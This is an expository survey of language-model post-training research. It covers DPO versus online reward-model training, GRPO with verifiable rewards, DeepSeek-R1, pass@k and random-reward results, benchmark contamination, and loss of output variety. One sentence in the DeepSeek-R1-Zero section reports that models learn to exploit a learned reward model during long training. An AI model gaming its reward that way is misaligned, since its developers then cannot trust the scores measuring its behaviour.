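DPO does not need a separate reward model, but in most published evaluations the two-stage method still did better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They use "offline training" to mean running DPO on a fixed set of comparisons. Online training fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model on its own outputs, scored by the reward model.

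They first prove that reinforcement learning on a learned reward and DPO give the same result under three conditions. The reward model and the language model must be able to express the same set of rewards, training must find the exact optimum at every stage, and the language model must be able to represent that optimum. Both methods then maximise the same likelihood over the same set of rewards, so they arrive at the same reward. Reinforcement learning only converts this reward into the model that DPO would have found directly.

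The result also makes sense because all the human judgements are in the original comparisons. Neither the model's own samples nor the reward model can add new ones.

In practice, online training did better than offline training even when Swamy and colleagues made the two methods as similar as possible. They trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit comparisons and used DPO for both methods. For the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new comparison. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training won by about 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of data. It also improved models that had already gone through offline training, without any new human judgements.

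Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

| Possible advantage of online training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the model closer to its starting point | Use the same form of penalty for both methods | Online training still did better |
| Extra samples make the optimum easier to find | Nearly triple the prompts for online training | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use comparisons of summaries from a single model | Online training still improved the offline-trained model |
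| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs | Use different kinds of reward model to pick the best of n summaries | Separate reward models did better, but they were also more accurate on familiar outputs |

They then asked why a separate reward model should be more accurate, given the same data and the same starting network. Their answer is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, which they call a generation–verification gap. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, so a reward model can learn a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then finds a model that does well by that rule. Offline training has to learn how to write directly from the comparisons, so it searches among many more possibilities.

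Suppose the comparisons in the weekend example cover only 10 of the 70 specific replies. A reward model might learn the simple rule that specific replies beat vague ones, and online training would then raise the probability of all 70. DPO could generalise the same way, but it must express the rule through the probabilities of individual tokens, and it may mostly raise the probability of the 10 replies in the data.

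If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. Online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another test, they measured quality with ROUGE-L. A reward model needs to know the reference summary to predict ROUGE-L, and a model that knew the reference could write it down. Online training brought no improvement. The models had not reached their limit, because further offline training raised the score slightly.

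The tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. Two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and 25 two-word samples may include few distinct summaries to compare. All the experiments also used summaries of Reddit posts. A much smaller reward model picked summaries almost as well as one the size of the language model, which is further evidence that judging is the simpler task.

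In the version published in 2026, Swamy and colleagues say the benefit of online training is that it needs less data, so offline training should catch up with unlimited comparisons. In their experiments, the gap between the two methods stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. They take this to mean that learning to write summaries directly would need far more comparisons than the dataset contains. They expect online training to have a larger advantage in tasks that require more planning, such as conversations over several turns, but did not test this.

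## Rewards that check the answer, 2024 to 2026

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging is easier than writing. If so, rewards should work best where a simple program can do the judging. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run generated code against unit tests. Developers call the resulting score a verifiable reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It needs no labellers and no reward model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, report that training with verifiable rewards is now the basis of most open reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Checking programs make mistakes, but the main dispute since 2025 has been about what training with even a faultless check adds to a model already trained by maximum likelihood.

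### Scoring a group of answers

Most developers combine verifiable rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. PPO trains a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect, whereas GRPO uses the average of the group. For each question it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers by random sampling, for example 16.
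2. The checking program gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1.
3. Each answer gets a weight, called its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets a weight of $0.75/0.43$, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

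| Correct answers out of 16 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with hard questions. A model that answers a question correctly in 1% of attempts will fail all 16 about 85% of the time.

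Like PPO, GRPO limits how far each update can move the model. Developers generate answers in large batches and use them for several updates, so the model has usually changed a little by the time it trains on a given answer. Let $\rho_i$ be the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

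where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an answer with a positive weight gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%. Many programs apply this limit to each token separately. Developers often add a KL penalty as well.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known demonstration that rewarding correct answers works without example solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a likelihood-trained model. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would restrict the search for good ways to reason. The prompt only asked the model to put its reasoning and its answer between different markers. The reward added a score for a correct answer to a score for following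 this format.

Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are far above the average human competitor's. During training, the model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and increasingly included checks of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches.

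Guo and colleagues used no reward model for reasoning tasks because they had found that a model learns to exploit one during long training. But rewarding correct answers did not make the reasoning more readable, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. They therefore trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, first with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, then with two rounds of reward training and another round of fine-tuning in between.

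| Stage | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General replies (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reward only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuned on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Then reward training on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The final model was hardly better at mathematics than the one trained on the reward alone, but much better at almost everything a user would notice. The 59.0% in the second row is weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning, which used only a few thousand examples, compared with 5.3 million checked answers for reinforcement learning.

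The phrase "without example solutions" also describes only the reward stage. The starting model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics from the web, and Guo and colleagues conclude that such models have substantial potential for reasoning before any reward training.

### Why a reward can succeed where next-token training stalls

Nobody knows exactly which worked solutions DeepSeek-V3 Base had seen, so its success does not explain why it needed reward training to produce such solutions. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using a task whose data they controlled completely.

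The model receives a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and must output their product, known as the parity. A share $p$ of the training examples contains a worked solution, which lists the running product after each number. For the input −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, the worked solution is −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and the last number is the answer. The remaining examples contain only the answer, which for this input is −1.

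Worked solutions are easy to learn, because each step multiplies the previous result by a single number. Learning to give the product in one step is believed to take a number of examples that grows exponentially with $d$. After ordinary next-token training, the model therefore writes a correct worked solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, which is right half the time. Its accuracy under random sampling is

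$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

Under greedy choice, the result depends on whether $p$ is above or below one third. A worked solution always starts by copying the first input number, and a guess matches that number half the time. The copied number is thus the most probable first token, with a probability of $(1+p)/2$. The model must then either stop or continue. Among all outputs that start this way, the share that continues is

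$$\frac{p}{(1+p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This is below one half whenever $p$ is below one third. With $p = 0.25$, the model has a 40% chance of continuing and a 60% chance of stopping. Greedy choice therefore always stops, outputs the first number as the answer, and is right half the time. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of 50 numbers with $p = 0.25$, and its greedy accuracy was still about 50% after some 13 million examples.

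A correctness reward solves this problem because worked solutions are always right, while guesses are right only half the time. Suppose each round of training samples answers, keeps the correct ones, and continues likelihood training on those. The kept answers contain worked solutions and correct guesses in the ratio $p$ to $(1-p)/2$, so the odds of a worked solution double in every round. With $p = 0.25$, one round raises the share of worked solutions to 40%, which is enough for greedy choice to succeed. With $p = 0.01$, greedy choice succeeds after six rounds. In the experiment with 50 numbers, accuracy rose from chance to 100% soon after reward training began, and the answers grew from one token to 50.

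Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for a simplified linear model. The model learns parity efficiently through next-token training followed by rounds of training with a reward, as long as worked solutions are not exponentially rare. The proof uses a reward that checks the whole worked solution, while most experiments use one that checks only the answer.

Every part of the usual explanation for poor outputs applies to this task. The data contain too few worked solutions, and greedy decoding then makes the model behave as if there were none. A developer who knew that long answers were better could forbid short ones and get perfect accuracy with no further training, but a developer who uses the reward doesn't need to know this.

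The pattern also appeared in harder tasks. Reward training raised a small model's accuracy at multiplying five-digit numbers from nearly 0% to nearly 100% under greedy choice, even when only 10% of its training examples showed any working. With seven-digit numbers and the same 10%, next-token training never taught the model the worked method, so reward training had no worked method to reinforce. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, only 5% of them with worked solutions. Reward training quickly raised this model to the level of one that had seen worked solutions for every problem. It then kept improving, with answers unlike any in the fine-tuning data, probably because it was drawing on its original training.

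### Base models given hundreds of attempts

Before reward training, the multiplication model already wrote a correct worked solution in about 10% of random samples, so 22 samples would have included a correct one about 90% of the time. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Judged by greedy choice alone, the model seemed to gain an entirely new ability from reward training.

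Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare reward-trained models with the base models they started from. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models on mathematics, programming, and problems with images. The reward-trained models solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

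Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and another in 2%, and reward training changes these rates to 95% and zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 11% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first. The base model has the higher average chance of solving a problem once each model gets at least nine attempts.

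In one training run by Yue and colleagues, the success rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts kept falling. Base models could solve nearly all the problems that their reward-trained versions could, and they gave the trained models' solutions a high probability. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but does not teach it new ways to reason.

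By contrast, a Qwen model trained by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is probably because the stronger model's solutions add outside information, while a reward of 0 or 1 only grades the model's own solutions.

Guessing can also raise mathematics scores at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit a given answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school problems, the base model had at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but stricter scoring did not remove the base models' successes. Programming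 results, which are less open to guessing, showed the same trend.

Memorised answers are a more serious concern. Qwen2.5 models can reproduce parts of some of these benchmarks from memory, as the random-reward experiments below show. This could inflate a base model's score at large $k$, but it would not explain the results for Llama or for programming problems published after the models were trained.

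Other results point to real gains beyond the base model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained a Qwen model on them with correct rewards. Its accuracy rose above the base model's success rate within 16 attempts, which they had taken as a plausible upper bound on the base model's ability. In Jelassi and colleagues' programming experiment, a reward for passing tests also raised success within 16 attempts. Neither result directly contradicts Yue and colleagues, since 16 is a small number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explicitly takes the opposite view from Yue and colleagues, arguing that reward training can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

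A curriculum that starts with short problems could help because the model solves them often enough to learn from its successes. If a model gets each step of a calculation right half the time, it completes 20 steps correctly about once in a million attempts, and no realistic group of samples will contain a success to reinforce. If training on short problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will complete the 20 steps 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

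Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually include every solution. Success on a single attempt measures what a user gets, while success within $k$ attempts (pass@k), for large $k$, measures how much a perfect checker could extract from the model's samples. Failure on all $k$ attempts shows only that correct answers are rarer than about one in $k$. No feasible pass@k test of Olivecrona and colleagues' starting model would have found the drug celecoxib, yet reward training made it a common output, helped by partial credit that a reward of 0 or 1 does not give.

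Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence about reward training as it was done in early 2025, mostly on models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and a fixed set of problems. They left open whether models from much larger training runs would eventually overtake the base model.

### Rewards assigned at random

If reward training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to contain much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on several rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and measured the gain on the MATH-500 benchmark.

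| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards improved the Qwen model almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on problems from AIME 2025. A random reward doesn't favor any answer on average, so the gain is puzzling in the same way as the 2019 result in which a constant reward raised BLEU scores.

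Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the base Qwen models did much worse on questions wrapped in the official chat format. Much of the apparent improvement from reward training came from adapting to that format, which only returned the model to its score on plain questions with greedy decoding. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reward training should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

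#### Clipping

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the remaining gains to the clipping rule in GRPO. With a limit of 20%, the rule lets a token with a probability of 50% rise by 10 percentage points, but a token with a probability of 1% by only 0.2. Random updates would otherwise cancel out, but this asymmetry favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help it with mathematics, so strengthening that tendency raises its score. A model with less useful tendencies would not gain from the same effect.

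However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derive limits on the size of this bias and find it too small to teach the model anything useful by itself. In their analysis, clipping makes a model more confident, but confidence alone does not reliably make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute these gains to strong models writing few wrong answers, so that random rewards rarely reinforce one and do less damage.

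#### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models' training data included questions from the MATH-500 benchmark. They gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the Qwen model's rates fell to 0% and 2%.

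On the newly generated arithmetic problems, rewards for correct answers steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve it, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. If strong mathematical ability were enough for a model to benefit from random rewards, they should have helped here too.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. As training with wrong rewards progressed, Qwen gave MATH-500 answers increasingly high probabilities, while its predictions of the full texts, questions included, got worse. Llama's predictions of both the answers and the full texts got worse. Yan and colleagues traced Qwen's retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20, and they could raise or lower its score on the contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular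 neurons there. Qwen improved slightly on uncontaminated questions, and it improved on the same ones whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They attribute this gain mainly to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

#### Readiness to improve

Contamination cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found them on newly generated problems. They compared intermediate versions of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, published by its developers. Versions from early in training barely improved even with correct rewards, and later versions from before mid-training improved only with correct rewards. Random rewards could also help versions from mid-training, the phase in which the developers switched to a smaller, high-quality mixture of data. A version's starting accuracy did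 not predict its improvement well. Two versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

Mao and colleagues then tested whether strong models gain because they write fewer wrong answers. They trained two versions of a model, one from just before mid-training and one from just after it began, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards.

| Version that wrote the answers | Version trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain in points | Best accuracy in 16 runs |
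|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | Before mid-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Before mid-training | In mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| In mid-training | Before mid-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| In mid-training | In mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical material, so the quality of the answers can't be the only cause. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Training with random rewards still raised the best run from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but had almost no effect without that instruction. The training seems to have strengthened a general way of answering mathematics questions that the model had already learned but seldom used.

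The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. Choosing the best of 16 or 32 runs requires scoring them against correct answers, so the selection uses information that the reward left out. The average gains in the table are much smaller, and a developer who trained only once would usually see a modest gain or none.

Contamination is the most convincing explanation for the large gains on MATH-500, and together with the format effect it probably accounts for most of them. The OLMo results show that random rewards can also bring out genuine abilities, though not reliably. Clipping has the weakest support of the three explanations. Gupta and Joshi still consider the mechanism unsettled, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping rules and models.

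The dispute also weakens much of the earlier evidence for new reward methods, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing at least two model families, adding random and format-only rewards as controls, and using problems published after the model's release.

### How much of the gap lies in the log loss

The experiments above support the common view that reward training carries over to new problems better than supervised fine-tuning does, but only when good examples are scarce, as in the parity task. When a stronger model can supply worked solutions, fine-tuning on them works very well.

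It is less clear which method makes a model forget more. Reward training should probably disturb other abilities less than imitation of unfamiliar texts, because it adjusts the probabilities of texts the model already writes. But InstructGPT still got worse at several standard tests, and Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an error-prone reward lowered a small Llama model's score on general science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

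Some of the weakness of supervised fine-tuning comes from its loss function, and changing the loss requires no reward. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied the family of losses

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the usual loss, $-\log p$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is simply $1 - p$. The strength with which training pushes up the score of the correct token is $p^\alpha(1-p)$:

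| Probability of the correct token | Push under $-\log p$ | Push under $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The usual log loss puts most of its weight on tokens the model considers very unlikely, while the alternative, $1-p$, gives them almost none. If a model earns a reward of 1 for producing the example's next token and 0 for any other, its expected reward is $p$, so minimising $1-p$ maximises this reward exactly, without any sampling. Another recent method, maximum likelihood reinforcement learning, instead brings reward training closer to the log loss.

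Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same set of worked math solutions and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks. They also tried excluding all tokens with a probability below 20% from the usual loss.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | $-\log p$ | $-\log p$, unlikely tokens left out | $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97% | 17.00% | 32.04% | 32.75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23% | 22.67% | 38.16% | 36.51% |
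| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49% | 11.10% | 18.65% | 19.11% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91% | 6.49% | 10.33% | 10.56% |

For the smallest model, the new loss nearly doubled the average score. Leaving out unlikely tokens worked almost as well, so the usual loss apparently does harm by training the model to reproduce wording to which it assigns low probability. With the usual loss, this model did worse after fine-tuning than before it on three of the five benchmarks. On olympiad problems, its score fell from 14.88% to 12.09%, whereas with $1-p$ it rose to 26.66%. Some of the apparent forgetting after supervised fine-tuning may thus come from the log loss.

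The Qwen figures need the same caution as the random-reward results, because several of these benchmarks are contaminated and a loss that preserves the model's existing predictions would also preserve memorised answers. But DeepSeekMath and LLaMA also improved, and Wu and colleagues found little sign that LLaMA had memorised MATH-500. Li and colleagues did not run reward training on the same data, so their experiment doesn't measure how much of reward training's advantage over fine-tuning would remain with the new loss.

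The advantage of $1-p$ depended on the probability a model gave the correct tokens before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81. For medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.50, the two losses performed about equally. For puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, the average was about 0.01, and the usual loss was clearly better. A push proportional to $p(1-p)$ is tiny when $p$ is 0.01, so the alternative loss, much like a policy gradient, can hardly teach a model to produce tokens it gives almost no probability.

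## Loss of variety under reward training, 2023 to 2026

The chatbots of 2015 gave the same dull answer to many different questions. Reward-trained models give much more informative answers, but they often repeat the same answer when given the same question again. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) shows six replies from the language model Qwen3-8B to a request for one well-received book, and all six recommend *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In 100 attempts at naming a shade of blue, the model produced about 18 different shades.

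Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Users can easily miss it because each sees only a few outputs. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes. The figure was 12% in a collection of 1,442 published human poems, although the collection's smaller size probably exaggerates the difference. The models also used thousands of rarer rhymes, so they can write more varied poems than they usually do.

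As the weekend example showed, the expected-reward objective does not favor varied replies, because a good reply receives the same reward the hundredth time as the first.

### How much variety a KL penalty preserves

Developers have mostly relied on the KL penalty to preserve variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best model under the penalty gives a nonzero probability to every output the starting model could produce, and concludes that such a model cannot collapse.

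The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can still be too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of two outputs under the optimum, $P^*(y) \propto P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

$$\log \frac{P^*(y_1)}{P^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{P_0(y_1)}{P_0(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

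Suppose two replies are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the first reply only 52.5% of the time. But with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.02$, the odds in its favour at the optimum are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, so a user would see the other reply about once in 150 tries. With $\beta = 0.001$, the odds are more than $10^{43}$ to 1. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) lists 0.04 and 0.001 as values that developers used in early training with verifiable rewards, and adds that most current recipes leave out the penalty.

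The penalty's weight, $\beta$, also determines whether a rare but better output can become more likely than a common one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the starting model, while another had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. After training, the two are equally likely if $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13. A stronger penalty favours the common output and a weaker one favours the better output, so only a narrow range of weights keeps both.

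When rewards are equal, as for correct answers under a verifiable reward, the last term of the formula is zero. An answer that starts 15 times as likely as another correct answer stays 15 times as likely, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the optimum never makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the common one. This objection is weaker, though, because the optimum keeps all the variety the starting model had among correct answers.

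Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* blames the reverse direction and proposes a method that approximates the forward one, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the reverse direction. GX-Chen and colleagues respond that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more, and report that neither direction worked well by itself in their experiments. But their formula for a forward penalty suggests that direction makes some difference. In the example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a forward penalty with $\beta = 0.02$ gives odds of about 10 to 1, compared with 148 to 1 for the usual reverse penalty.

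### Drift between equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. With the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The optimal solution would have kept the starting model's proportions of the two numbers, so unless those were already very uneven, the training process must have removed the other number.

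One reason is that likely outputs receive larger updates. Sinha and colleagues describe this with an equation for idealised training on a choice between separate outcomes:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and wrong answers make up the rest. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is then $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$, and the more common answer pulls ahead. Sinha and colleagues conclude that its lead grows exponentially. This seems too strong for equal rewards, because the advantages shrink towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, which slows the drift.

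Random sampling also reduces variety, even when the average update is zero. Suppose two replies each have a 50% probability, and a chance update is equally likely to move the split to 60/40 or 40/60. Each reply's average probability is still 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 in both cases. Huang and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, this noise lowers the expected entropy at each step when a model trains repeatedly on its own samples. This holds even if every sample is penalized with a reward of −1. The result agrees with Choshen and colleagues' finding that a constant reward made a translation model's probabilities more peaked.

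### What each training stage did to Olmo 3

These arguments explain why reward training can reduce variety, but measuring how much of the loss it causes requires comparing models from before and after each training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues had found by 2023 that RLHF makes a model's replies more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Later studies differed on the cause, attributing the loss to DPO, the reward stage or supervised fine-tuning.

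Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published a version from every stage. The versions form three lineages that all start from the same base model:

- The Think models first learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other reasoning models, one of them DeepSeek-R1. DPO followed, then reward training.
- The Instruct models went through the same three stages with examples from a wider range of sources.
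- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reward training.

For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 outputs at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any reasoning that preceded the final answer. A separate network converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Semantic variety was the average distance between these lists. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

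| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss in both full lineages came before reward training. The loss from fine-tuning on narrow data can be partly reversible. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model, and their own fine-tuning raised variety from about 38% to 62% of the original level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range of sources in the Instruct fine-tuning data, although they note that it could partly come from retraining a model that had already collapsed.

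Reward training may have reduced variety more than the table suggests. The Think models may have inherited some of their sameness from their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through two rounds of reward training. The averages over 15 tasks also hide a large loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that is among the tasks closest to the reward. In the Instruct lineage, the reward stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety on these problems.

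The 93% for RL-Zero is encouraging, but these models also improved little. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly in a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. The stories may have stayed varied because reward training barely changed how the models write them.

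The study covers models from one family, all the same size, and the fine-tuning data differed between the lineages. Its reward stage used verifiable rewards without a KL penalty, so it provides little evidence about training on a reward model of human preferences, which Kirk and colleagues had examined.

#### Different measures, different answers

Variety can appear to rise or fall depending on how it is measured. For stories by the final Think model, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model had learned to tell similar stories in more varied words. The distinct-word counts that researchers used for the chatbots of 2015 and 2016 would have shown an improvement in variety.

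Some loss of variety is also desirable, because wrong answers can vary widely. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct outputs only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained. The share was between 57% and 64% on mathematics and less than 10% on one programming test, where nearly all of the lost variety had come from incorrect outputs.

The remaining variety affects how much a user gains from repeated attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had less room to improve, but gains also differed between models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems, for example, an RL-Zero model gained 15 points, while a Think model that the researchers had prevented from reasoning gained 7.

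Correctness can't justify the loss of variety in stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, while those from the final Think and Instruct models were about as varied as 2.6. Yet the judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's. A trained model is therefore the better choice for writing a single story, though the base model may be more useful for generating ten story ideas.

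### Narrow examples and one-sided preferences

Experiments on other models also suggest that fine-tuning can remove variety even without any reward. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) collected stories beginning with "Once upon a time" from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with up to 72 billion parameters, and used another model to label features such as the location, genre and main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the trend was usually reversed among the released instruction-following versions.

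In Springer and colleagues' own fine-tuning runs, models that better predicted unseen examples from the fine-tuning data wrote less varied stories, and training on more examples reduced variety further. A possible reason is that the examples cover fewer kinds of story than the original training data, in which case likelihood training should reduce variety.

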